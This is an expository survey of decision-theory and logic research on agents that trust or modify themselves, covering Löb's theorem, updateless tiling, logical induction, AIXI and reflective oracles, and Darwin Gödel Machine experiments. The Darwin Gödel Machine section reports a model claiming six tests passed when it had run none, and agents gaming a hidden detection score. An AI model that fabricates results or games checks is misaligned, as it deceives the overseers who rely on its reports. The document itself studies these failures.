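An agent that doesn't modify itself will be an exact copy of itself tomorrow. If it has a strict safety requirement, it may want to destroy itself because it can't prove that this copy will be safe. Waterfall agents avoid this only by rewriting themselves whenever they examine their own code.

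An agent has similar trouble trusting its own past reasoning. Suppose an agent that has run out of memory proves a difficult theorem S and writes it in a notebook. When it reads the entry a week later, it can infer that it once proved S, but it would again need □S → S to conclude that S is true. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested that the agent could act on "S is provable" as if it were S, without believing S. This more or less solves the notebook problem, but it doesn't overcome the original obstacle.

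Another test in the post is whether an agent can save time by imitating a copy that has already solved the same problem. One commenter objected that if a reliable predictor told the agent it was about to take some act, the agent could infer that the act must be safe and take it for that reason. The same kind of circular reasoning made the agent in the five-and-ten problem take the $5. The post's author replied by requiring that the copy reach its decision on its own. That seems right, and it also explains what goes wrong with the button, where every version of the agent relies on the next one to have done the reasoning.

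Finite agents also face the problem posed by Löb's theorem. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for limited proof searches.

### When expected utility maximizers approve their successors

An agent that relies on probabilities doesn't need to be certain that its successor's conclusions are true. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this to ask when an expected utility maximizer would choose not to interfere with its later self. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them.

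Ordinary expected utility maximizers don't always tile, meaning they sometimes prefer to replace their own decision procedure with a different one. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses, because paying would only lose it $10. But before the toss, an agent that would pay after heads has an expected gain of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, while one that would refuse has an expected gain of $0. The agent would therefore rewrite itself before the toss into one that pays.

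Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything, so it pays. Demski and colleagues study two versions of UDT.

The later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification if the world is "fair", meaning that utility depends on what the agent does and not on how its code is written. This is because, for any policy that modifies the agent, another policy produces the same outward behavior without the modification, and in a fair world the two have equal value.

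However, this agent has already planned every later action, so it never has to trust reasoning it hasn't done. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had required an account of self-trust to work even when an agent can't predict what its successor will do.

UDT 1.0 meets this requirement better because it chooses one act at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows which request it is answering. If its credence that it chooses red on the other occasion is p, then pressing red has an expected value of $5p and pressing green has an expected value of $10(1 − p), so it presses red whenever p is above 2/3. Such an agent would prefer to rewrite itself into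 one that always presses green.

Demski and colleagues can rule out such cases by assuming that the acts of any policy at least as good as the agent's own also look at least as good one by one. They reject this as an explanation of trust, since it nearly amounts to assuming that the agent's decisions are good. Their main theorem replaces it with five assumptions, under which UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself:

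- Each modification fixes the agent's response to one observation, and can't force a further modification.
- Modifying itself is worth exactly as much as behaving the same way outwardly and later choosing the fixed response freely.
- The agent values "whatever choice turns out best" at least as highly as any particular choice.
- The best response to one observation stays the best when the agent also considers its response to another.
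- The agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule, though it may not know which act the rule will select.

Suppose an agent will choose this afternoon between a press, which it values at 6, and a lathe, which it values at 8. This morning it can modify itself in a way that determines which one it will choose.

1. By the second assumption, fixing the lathe is worth 8 and fixing the press is worth 6.
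2. By the third, leaving the choice to "whatever turns out best" is worth at least 8.
3. By the other assumptions, that is what its unmodified self will choose, so the agent has no reason to install the change.

The result depends mainly on the third assumption. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its afternoon calculation will wrongly select the press. It then values leaving the choice open at 7 and prefers to commit to the lathe now. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They consider the assumption too strong and present their results as mathematical sketches.

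Their proofs also need an agent that can form expectations about its own expectations. They hope to base a more realistic theorem on logical induction, but an updateless agent that starts with poor beliefs about mathematics may commit itself to poor choices. They want the agent to use what it later works out whenever that helps, but don't yet know how to ensure this.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a preliminary note that follows up this work, weakens the third assumption. If the agent undervalues its open choice by at most ε, it never prefers a modification by more than ε. In the lathe example, ε is 1. The note also gives conditions under which this gap, averaged over all rounds so far, approaches zero for an agent that learns the values of its choices from experience.

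This would be an advance, since the agent no longer has to know the value of a choice it hasn't worked out. But an average is a weak safeguard against permanent changes. An agent that wanted to modify itself at rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on would do so only seven times in the first million rounds. That share is negligible, but one bad modification could do permanent harm. Demski and colleagues had already noted that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change is, because it never observes all the consequences.

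The note's first result also requires that the agent's act in one situation carry no information about its act in another. Suppose act A is worth 0.9 if the agent responds well elsewhere and 0.2 if it responds badly, while act B is worth 0.8 or 0.1. A is worth 0.1 more than B whichever response the agent gives. But if the agent responds badly when it chooses A and well when it chooses B, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.8. The note gives ways to drop this requirement, one of which makes the agent explore. Exploring is dangerous because, as mentioned earlier, some acts can't be undone.

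### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give up proof because they think it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. Their system instead tries changes and measures the results.

It starts with one coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. The model itself stays fixed, and the agent can rewrite only the code around it. Each round works as follows:

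1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scores raise an agent's chance of selection, and having many offspring lowers it, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and then on 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents face 200 tasks in total.
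4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The improvements included editing files more precisely and making several attempts at a task, then choosing the best.

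Keeping the weaker agents helped. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored below their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them. The system also did better than a version in which the original agent made all the changes and a version that kept only the latest agent.

The gains carried over to another benchmark and another underlying model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. No Gödel machine has improved itself considerably, but these results are good evidence that an agent can do so without proving anything.

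But the scores can't provide the guarantee that Yudkowsky wanted. With 200 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a rise from 20% to 50%, but 200 tasks are too few to rule out rare disasters. An agent that destroys its own files on 1.5% of tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 200 tasks without doing so.

A benchmark also measures only what its designers thought to measure. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the model from making up tool results. In one log it said that six tests had passed, though it had run none. They scored agents partly by searching the logs for markers of made-up results. They hid the checking code from the agents, because agents gamed the score more often when they could see it. Even so, they report that one agent pursued the score without solving the underlying problem.

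Proof and testing are partly compatible because they have been proposed for different kinds of change. Yudkowsky recommended something like proof only for certain changes, such as those that could alter how an agent represents its goals. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes tools and working methods, runs in an isolated environment, and keeps old versions to return to, so a bad rewrite wastes some computing time. Testing is a sensible way to approve changes that can be undone, but it is much riskier when they can't be.

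Later systems still rely on testing but measure something different. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that scores better at coding will also be better at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. If one agent scores 50% and its descendants average 40%, while another scores 40% and its descendants average 55%, the second agent ranks higher.

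According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang's group proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. But the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the system has to estimate it from those it has tested. Another successor, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), also evolves coding agents.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents can't edit the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a less restricted 2026 system, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can also be modified. A mistake in that procedure could affect every later rewrite, but a benchmark can test only the agents the procedure has produced so far.

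## Judging beliefs by whether limited bettors can exploit them

The agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A was certain to lose 0.20. With credences of 0.51 in each, it would have lost only 0.02. Under the standard theory, both sets of credences are simply incoherent, and so are those of an agent that has overlooked one difficult theorem. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (2015) explains that if people can't obey the probability axioms, a theory that only separates perfect agents from imperfect ones gives them little guidance.

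One way to make coherence useful to agents with limited computing power is to measure how far they fall short of it. Another is to test them only against bettors they could be expected to withstand.

### Degrees of incoherence

A bettor who doubles the stakes doubles the agent's loss, although the agent's credences stay the same. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, therefore divide the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets. The agent's rate of incoherence is the highest such ratio that a bettor can reach. It depends on how one measures size. For credences of 0.6 and 0.6, and one ticket on each of A and not-A, the guaranteed loss is 0.20 and the ratios are:

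| Measure of size | Size | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of tickets | 2 | 0.10 |
| Larger of the two numbers of tickets | 1 | 0.20 |
| Most the agent can lose on each ticket, added up | 1.20 | 0.17 |
| Most the bettor can lose on each ticket, added up | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The bettor does best here with equal numbers of tickets on A and not-A. With 1.2 tickets on A for every ticket on not-A, the guaranteed loss falls to 0.12 and the rate in the top row falls to about 0.05. At a ratio of 1.5 to 1, the guaranteed loss disappears.

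Suppose A is the statement "8,051 is prime". A calculation can now reduce the agent's rate by an amount that depends on what the bettor knows. The table measures size by the total number of tickets.

| What the agent has worked out | Credence in "prime" | Credence in "not prime" | Rate if the bettor can't factor 8,051 | Rate if the bettor can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
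| The two credences should add up to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| No prime up to 79 divides 8,051 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 8,051 = 83 × 97 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing each credence by their total is enough to protect the agent from a bettor who knows only that a number is either prime or not. Against a bettor who knows the factors, the agent's loss rate rises from 0.50 to 0.89 when it tests the primes up to 79 as divisors, even though testing them was sensible.

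In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) propose using these rates as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics, to answer Savage's question of how an agent can learn merely by computing. But an agent can't calculate its rate in the last column until it knows whether 8,051 is prime, and by then it no longer needs the guide.

Some measures of a bet's size are unsuitable for bets on mathematics. Suppose an agent sells a ticket that pays 1 if a theorem is true. If it sells the ticket for 0.90, it is certain to lose 0.10, which is also the most it can lose. Dividing the certain loss by the greatest possible loss therefore gives a rate of 1, and the rate would be the same if the agent had sold the ticket for 0.99. Dividing by the number of tickets gives the more sensible rates of 0.10 and 0.01.

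But even that measure rates spreading credence evenly no better, on average, than guessing. Suppose an agent gives each possible value of a distant digit of π a credence of 0.1. A bettor who knows the digit buys the winning ticket for 0.10, so the agent's rate is 0.90. An agent that picks a digit at random and is certain of it has a rate of 0 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, which also averages 0.90. Under the Brier score, however, spreading credence evenly gets half the average penalty of guessing. *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) argues for replacing Dutch book measures with strictly proper scoring rules, a family that includes the Brier score. Under such a rule, an agent always expects its own credences to score better than any others. The paper shows that if the rules for scoring accuracy and usefulness are similar enough, there is always some way to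 nudge incoherent credences toward coherence that is guaranteed to make them both more accurate and more useful.

### Prices, traders and exploitation

The other approach limits the bettors. It also gives up the search for one fixed assignment of probabilities, with good reason. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that if the probabilities give every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1, no formula of arithmetic can define them. Such a formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. They also try a weaker system based on what is provable instead of what is true. Its probabilities can be definable in arithmetic but still not computable.

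Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, ask instead for credences that a program can compute each day and keep improving forever. They treat the credences as prices in a market:

- Each day n, the agent posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and buys or sells tickets at that price. A ticket pays 1.00 if its sentence is true.
- A theorem prover slowly publishes theorems. By day n it might have published everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.
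- A world is plausible on day n if it makes every published theorem true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". It may still conflict with theorems that nobody has proved yet.
- A trader is a program that writes out a strategy each day, stating how many tickets to buy or sell at any given prices. It must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps stays below some fixed polynomial in n. A limit of n³, for example, allows 1,000 steps on day 10 and a million on day 100.

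A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus the value of its tickets in that world. The trader *exploits* the prices if its net worth has a lower bound but no upper bound across all days and all worlds plausible on those days. The agent is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits its prices.

Suppose the agent always charges 0.50 for a ticket on "1 + 1 = 2", a trader buys one ticket a day, and the theorem prover publishes the sentence on day 100. Before then, worlds where the sentence is false are still plausible, and in those worlds the trader is down by as much as 49.50. On day 100 those worlds stop being plausible, and the trader's net worth is 50. It then rises by 0.50 every day, so the trader exploits the agent.

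A trader can also exploit prices even if none of the sentences it bets on is ever settled. Suppose arithmetic can't prove either of two sentences but does prove that at least one of them is true. If a trader buys ten tickets on one at 0.20 each and ten on the other at 0.30 each, it pays 5. Once the prover publishes that theorem, the tickets are together worth at least 10 in every plausible world.

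This standard is a form of bounded coherence, and it is much weaker than the original one. An agent can sell a single ticket on an unproved theorem for 0.90 without violating it, because the agent loses only 0.10. The plausible worlds resemble Hacking's "personally possible" ones, but no plausible world makes both A and not-A true. An agent therefore can't excuse permanent credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A by failing to notice the contradiction, since a trader that sold it a ticket on each every day would gain 0.20 a day forever.

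### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

It isn't obvious that such prices exist. The agent has to set today's prices to suit what the traders will do, but what the traders do depends on today's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that finds them:

1. List all the traders, by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and stopping any program that exceeds its limit. On day n, consider the first n traders on the list.
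2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Scale down each copy's trades so that it can't lose more than its budget in any plausible world.
3. Add up all the trades, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The result is one combined trader, which can't lose more than 2 in total.
4. Search for prices at which the combined trader's trades today would gain it at most 2^(−n) in any world.

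Step 4 always succeeds because, as L. E. J. Brouwer proved, every continuous function from a cube to itself leaves some point unchanged. The cube here is the set of all possible lists of prices for the sentences being traded. The function raises each price by the number of tickets the combined trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, stopping at 1 and 0. If the function leaves a list of prices unchanged, then for each sentence the combined trader is either not trading, buying at 1, or selling at 0, so it can't profit. The algorithm finds prices close enough to such a list by trying one list after another.

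For example, suppose there is only one sentence, with price p. One trader buys 10(0.7 − p) tickets, where a negative number means a sale. Another buys 10(0.4 − p) but has half the weight, so its trade counts as 5(0.4 − p). Together they buy 10(0.7 − p) + 5(0.4 − p) = 9 − 15p tickets, which is zero when p is 0.6. At that price the first trader's trade counts as buying one ticket and the second's as selling one.

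The method requires each trader's purchases to change continuously with the price. Suppose a sentence is true exactly if its price today is below 0.3. If a trader could buy one ticket at any price below 0.3 and sell one at any other price, the agent would have no safe price. A continuous trader has to buy less and less as the price approaches 0.3, so at some price it makes no trade. The open intervals in the result of Christiano and his co-authors served the same purpose.

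By step 4, the combined trader's total gains can never exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which is 1. Suppose one trader on the list exploited the prices. Then one of its copies would have a large enough budget to exploit them too. That copy's gains, multiplied by its weight, would grow without limit, while all the other copies together could lose at most 2. The combined trader's gains would then also grow without limit, which contradicts the bound of 1, so no trader on the list can exploit the prices.

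### Distant digits of π

Garrabrant and colleagues consider a series of sentences of the form "this digit of π is a 7", where the dig
positions grow extremely fast. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is a number far too long to write out. Nobody could compute that digit in any realistic time, but the theorem prover would eventually prove or disprove the sentence.

If sevens make up a tenth of these digits, and no trader can pick out a group of them in which sevens are more or less common, the agent's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches 0.1. If the price kept dropping to 0.07, a trader could buy a ticket each time, waiting for the prover to settle it before buying another. A hundred tickets would cost 7.00 and pay about 10.00, and the trader's gains would grow without limit. If the price kept rising to 0.15, a trader could sell a hundred tickets for 15.00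 and pay out about 10.00.

The price of each sentence about a digit stays near 0.1 until the prover determines that digit, and then moves to 0 or 1.

Gaifman's limited sets of sentences gave no reason against a credence of 0.91 that a distant digit is 7. A logical inductor can't keep pricing distant digits that way, because a trader would profit by selling it tickets on 7. But it could have a credence of 0.91 that one particular digit, such as the 10^20th, is 7 for a very long time.

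### What follows from resisting the traders

The proofs of the other main theorems also show that if the prices lacked some desirable property, a trader could make unlimited gains from the defect.

The price of each sentence converges. If it fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a ticket when the price was low and sell it when the price was high, gaining at least 0.20 each time. Convergence rules out the endless swings that conditionalizing on theorems can cause. The limiting prices also obey the probability axioms and give every theorem a probability of 1.

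The agent learns patterns before it can verify them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes enormously long to run, and arithmetic can prove this for each input separately but not for all inputs at once. The price on day n of "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" will approach 1 as n grows, even if confirming the statement would take until long after day n. The prices of the three possible outputs will also approach a sum of 1, even while the agent has no idea which output is correct. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who, after verifying enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's formulas, could reasonably have come to trust the ones that were still unproved.

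The prices are calibrated in the sense that, among sentences priced at about 0.8, the share that are true will approach 0.8 if it converges. It may not converge if the sentences come in blocks. Suppose the blocks contain 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on sentences, and a different distant digit of π decides whether the sentences in each block are all true or all false. A price of 0.5 is right for every sentence. But if the fourth block is true, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and the agent looks badly calibrated. A later false block can reverse the imbalance.

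The agent also learns its own prices. If its price for a sentence on day n is clearly between two bounds, its price for the statement that this is so approaches 1. Some sentences refer to their own prices, such as "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 0.3". With one such sentence for each day, the prices approach 0.3, staying so close that no trader can profit by predicting whether they will be above or below it. The uncomputable assignment of Christiano et al. also gave such a sentence 0.3, but a program can compute these prices.

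Finally, the agent trusts its later prices. Its price today approaches the price it expects to have later. This is a version of van Fraassen's Reflection principle that also covers learning by calculation. Conditional on its later price for a sentence being above 0.95, the agent prices that sentence today at about 0.95 or higher.

The agent can trust its later self in general and still sensibly make an exception where it foresees that self will be wrong. For example, a sentence might be true exactly if its later price is below 0.5. Given that the later price will be exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so the agent prices it near 0. Given only that the later price will be extremely close to 0.5, the agent prices it at about 0.5.

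This trust comes from experience, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it. The agent can similarly come to trust Peano arithmetic. Its price for "no proof of at most n characters leads to a contradiction" approaches 1, even if n is replaced with any faster-growing computable function. But its price for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" never approaches 1, because Peano arithmetic can't prove this sentence.

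If arithmetic can't disprove a sentence, the sentence's price can't approach 0. Suppose it did. A trader with 1.00 could buy one ticket when the price fell below 1/2, another when it fell below 1/4, and so on. It would never spend more than 1.00, but its number of tickets would grow without limit, and all of them pay in a world that remains plausible forever. By the same argument, with sales instead of purchases, the price can't approach 1 unless the sentence is provable.

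### Limits of logical induction

The guarantees apply only in the long run. If all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 were changed to 0, it would still be a logical inductor, because traders can gain only a limited amount from one bad day. So no opinion on a given date can violate the standard. A researcher who had a credence of 0.8 that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2 didn't violate it, and a credence of 0.99 wouldn't have either.

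One also can't calculate how long the long run is. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. One could then find out whether any sentence S is provable:

1. Search for a proof of S.
2. Meanwhile, for smaller and smaller margins, calculate the day by which the price of S would have to be within that margin if S were a theorem, and check its price from then on.
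3. If S is provable, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, its price stays some distance from 1, so one of the checks fails.

No program can decide for every sentence whether arithmetic proves it, so the program that was supposed to calculate the day can't exist.

The algorithm is also extremely slow. If the combined trader deals in only ten sentences and the search tries prices in steps of 0.1, it may have to check about 26 billion lists of prices, each in 1,024 worlds. Real cases involve far more sentences and much finer steps. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that their algorithm is impractical, but compare it to theories of ideal prediction that no computer can carry out but that have inspired practical methods.

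*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), a 2020 research agenda, criticizes the theory for not providing upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do, or usable estimates of how much computation it will need for a given task. Many desirable properties follow from a single condition, which is strong evidence that the condition captures part of good reasoning. But the theory gives no guidance on how an agent with an hour to think about a conjecture should use that time.

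### Extending the standard to choices

Logical induction has no rule for choosing actions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using its probabilities to predict whether another program will cooperate. A program that relies on proofs either finds one within its limit or doesn't, while a logical inductor can adjust its confidence as the search goes on.

Using the prices to choose between acts is harder, because the five-and-ten problem arises again. If the agent takes the $5 bill, a ticket on "if I take the $10 bill, I get $0" pays 1.00, so traders have no reason to correct a high price for it. An agent that based its choices on such prices could keep taking the $5 bill forever.

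Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid this problem by judging an agent only on rewards it actually receives. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Hypotheses take the place of traders. A hypothesis recommends an option in each decision and promises a reward for it. The agent considers every hypothesis that a program can compute within a given time limit, and it is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

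- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if, over these tests, the total reward falls further and further short of the total promised.

Suppose that in each decision the agent can have either a distant binary digit of π, which is worth 0 or 1, or a sure amount x that changes from one decision to the next. If the agent can't predict the digits, one would expect it to take the digit when x is below 0.5 and the sure amount when x is above 0.5. The two conditions lead to this result as follows:

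1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises x. It always keeps its promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimate is at least x.
2. Another always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The digits average 0.5, so the hypothesis does better than it promises, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same holds for 0.499 and so on.
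3. The agent's estimates therefore approach at least the larger of x and 0.5. Since it may not overestimate, its rewards must be that high on average.
4. If it can't predict the digits, it can achieve this only by choosing the better option in nearly every decision.

If x alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, for example, the agent will average 0.55. It would get 0.45 by always taking the sure amount and 0.50 by always taking the digit.

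The agent can also handle an offer whose payoff depends on its own reasoning. One option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. No logically omniscient agent could choose the better option here. If it knew it would take the 0.5, the other option would be worth 1, so it would take that instead, but then that option would be worth 0, which is less than 0.5.

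An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the 0.5. It never receives the 1, because it gets 0 whenever it chooses the other option. Any hypothesis that recommends the other option and predicts more than 0.5 therefore fails its tests.

The same reasoning resolves a repeated version of the five-and-ten problem. If the $10 bill is worth 1 and the $5 bill 0.5, the hypothesis "take the 10 and get 1" is correct every time the agent tests it. The agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, so the agent takes the 10 in nearly every decision. The agent still tests taking the 10 even if it has a spurious proof that the 10 is worth nothing.

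Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if one option always guarantees a given reward, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high. Since declining to bet is such an option, the agent avoids Dutch books in the long run. It also learns to value random lotteries at their average payoff. A computationally limited agent can meet both conditions.

This improves on using prices alone, but it requires the agent to face repeated decisions and survive its tests. The agent has to test a hypothesis that promises a high reward for an irreversible act, just as it tests any other. The theory also assumes that the agent cares only about the reward from its present decision and ignores how that decision affects later ones, so it can't guide an agent considering a permanent change to itself. Oesterheld and his co-authors don't offer odds for a single bet on Goldbach's conjecture, and they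 argue that no theory could.

Under these conditions, two such agents who play each other repeatedly can settle on any pattern of play in which each gets more than it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. In the game of chicken, both drivers could swerve every time and get 6 each, although either would get 7 by going straight while the other swerved. They could also take turns going straight, for an average of 4.5 each. Both patterns are rational by this standard, so we can't use it to predict which one the agents will reach.

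## Using length of description in place of a prior probability

A logical inductor can start from almost any prices, because traders only have to correct them in the long run. Similarly, conditionalization specifies how an agent should change its credences, but not which credences it should have before it has any evidence. One way to choose these initial credences is to give more credence to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.

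### From lengths to weights

The description complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity (K), of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine (a computer that can run any program). *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) contrasts random strings with regular ones. The results of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly have a description complexity of about a million bits, because no program that produces them is much shorter than one that lists them. A program that prints a million zeros needs only about 20 bits to specify the number, plus a fixed amount for the instruction to print zeros. The first million binary digits of π are nearly as simple.

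A hypothesis whose shortest program is L bits long gets the weight 2^(−L), which is the chance that L tosses of a fair coin would spell out that program. A hypothesis whose shortest program is 3 bits shorter than another's gets 2³ = 8 times the weight. The weights never add up to more than 1 if no program is the beginning of another. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 get 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1.

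Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a series of bits. "Each bit is a fair coin toss" has a 10-bit program, and "every bit is 1" has a 13-bit program.

| Bits seen so far | Credence in "fair coin" | Credence in "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Three 1s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ten 1s | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Each 1 doubles the odds in favor of "always 1", so three 1s cancel the 3-bit difference in length. After that, the agent relies mainly on the evidence.

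Ray Solomonoff's predictor, which dates from the 1960s, uses description length to assign a prior weight to every hypothesis that a program can express. It gives shorter programs more weight, conditionalizes on the observed bits, and averages the programs' predictions using the updated weights. If a computable process generates the bits, then with probability 1 the predictor's probabilities approach those of that process.

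Starting out ignorant also adds only a limited amount of surprise in total. The surprise of an event with credence p is log₂(1/p) bits, so an event with a credence of 1/8 carries 3 bits. If the true process has a 100-bit program, the predictor's expected total surprise over the infinite future exceeds that of someone who knew the process by at most 100 bits. The same guarantee applied to the agent with two false hypotheses about a coin, except that here the initial credence is 2^(−100).

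### Why AIXI is missing from its own list

AIXI adds actions to this predictor. Its hypotheses are environments, programs that take AIXI's actions as input and return percepts. A percept consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. At each step, AIXI does the following:

1. It multiplies each environment's weight of 2^(−L) by the probability that the environment gave to the percepts so far.
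2. It uses the results to calculate the expected total discounted reward of every possible plan.
3. It takes the first action of the best plan and waits for the next percept.

No program can calculate even the predictor's probabilities exactly, because some programs run forever without printing another bit and no general method can identify them all. But one can approximate the probabilities from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that a list of hypotheses that includes everything one can approximate this way also includes Solomonoff's predictor.

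AIXI isn't even on that longer list, because it has to compare the values of different actions, and a program can't determine which value will end up higher while the estimates are still changing. If two AIXI agents meet, each is part of the other's environment, so neither has a true hypothesis about its environment, and the guarantee that their predictions will become accurate no longer applies.

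Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a list of programs that the other might be running, and Ann's program isn't on Bob's list. If Bob adds it, his credences and his best way of acting change, so he is now running a different program, which may not be on Ann's list. If she adds it, her program changes too. They need lists that already contain the programs of the agents who would use them, which is another fixed-point problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used the term "grain of truth" for the condition that an agent gives some credence to the truth.

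### Oracles that sometimes answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) found such a fixed point in *Reflective Oracles*. They begin with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither ever finishes. If both could predict correctly, one of them would always do better by switching.

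Computer scientists often study problems like this by imagining an oracle, a device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle can predict players that consult the oracle themselves, which an oracle that only determines whether ordinary programs stop can't do. Each question to a reflective oracle consists of a machine M, which may use the same oracle, and a number p. The oracle returns "yes" if M outputs 1 with probability above p, and "no" if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

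The random answers prevent contradictions when, for example, a machine checks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.3 and then does the opposite of what the answer implies.

- If the oracle always returned "yes", the machine would always output 0. Its probability of outputting 1 would be 0, so the answer should have been "no".
- If the oracle always returned "no", the machine would always output 1, so the answer should have been "yes".
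- If the oracle returns "yes" with probability 0.7, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3. That is exactly the threshold, so a random answer is allowed.

The sentence W, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%", also had 0.3 as its only fixed point. The agent in that case was slightly uncertain of its own credence, whereas the oracle randomizes. Fallenstein and her co-authors proved that some oracle answers all such questions consistently.

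An agent can choose between two actions by asking the oracle a single question. In one example, action 0 earns 20 dollars and action 1 earns 15. Suppose the utilities are 1 and 0.75. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability (u(action 1) − u(action 0) + 1)/2, which is 0.375, and asks whether that probability is above 0.5. The oracle answers "no", so the agent takes action 0. The same question works when the environment contains other agents that use the oracle, because the agent doesn't have to simulate them.

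However, Fallenstein and colleagues assume the agent has a program that computes what would happen under each action, including those it won't take. An agent in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong because it has to work this out from its own code, so they have assumed that problem away.

They also show that the agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone, and that each equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. The game of chicken, for example, has three equilibria. In two, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and in the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3. The oracle determines which equilibrium occurs, and the theory provides no basis for choosing one oracle over another.

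If AIXI's hypotheses are programs that can consult a reflective oracle, AIXI can be one of its own hypotheses. No computer can implement a reflective oracle, but Jan Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that a program can approximate some of them. The program's estimates of how likely each answer is eventually become as accurate as one likes, although nobody can tell how accurate they are at a given time.

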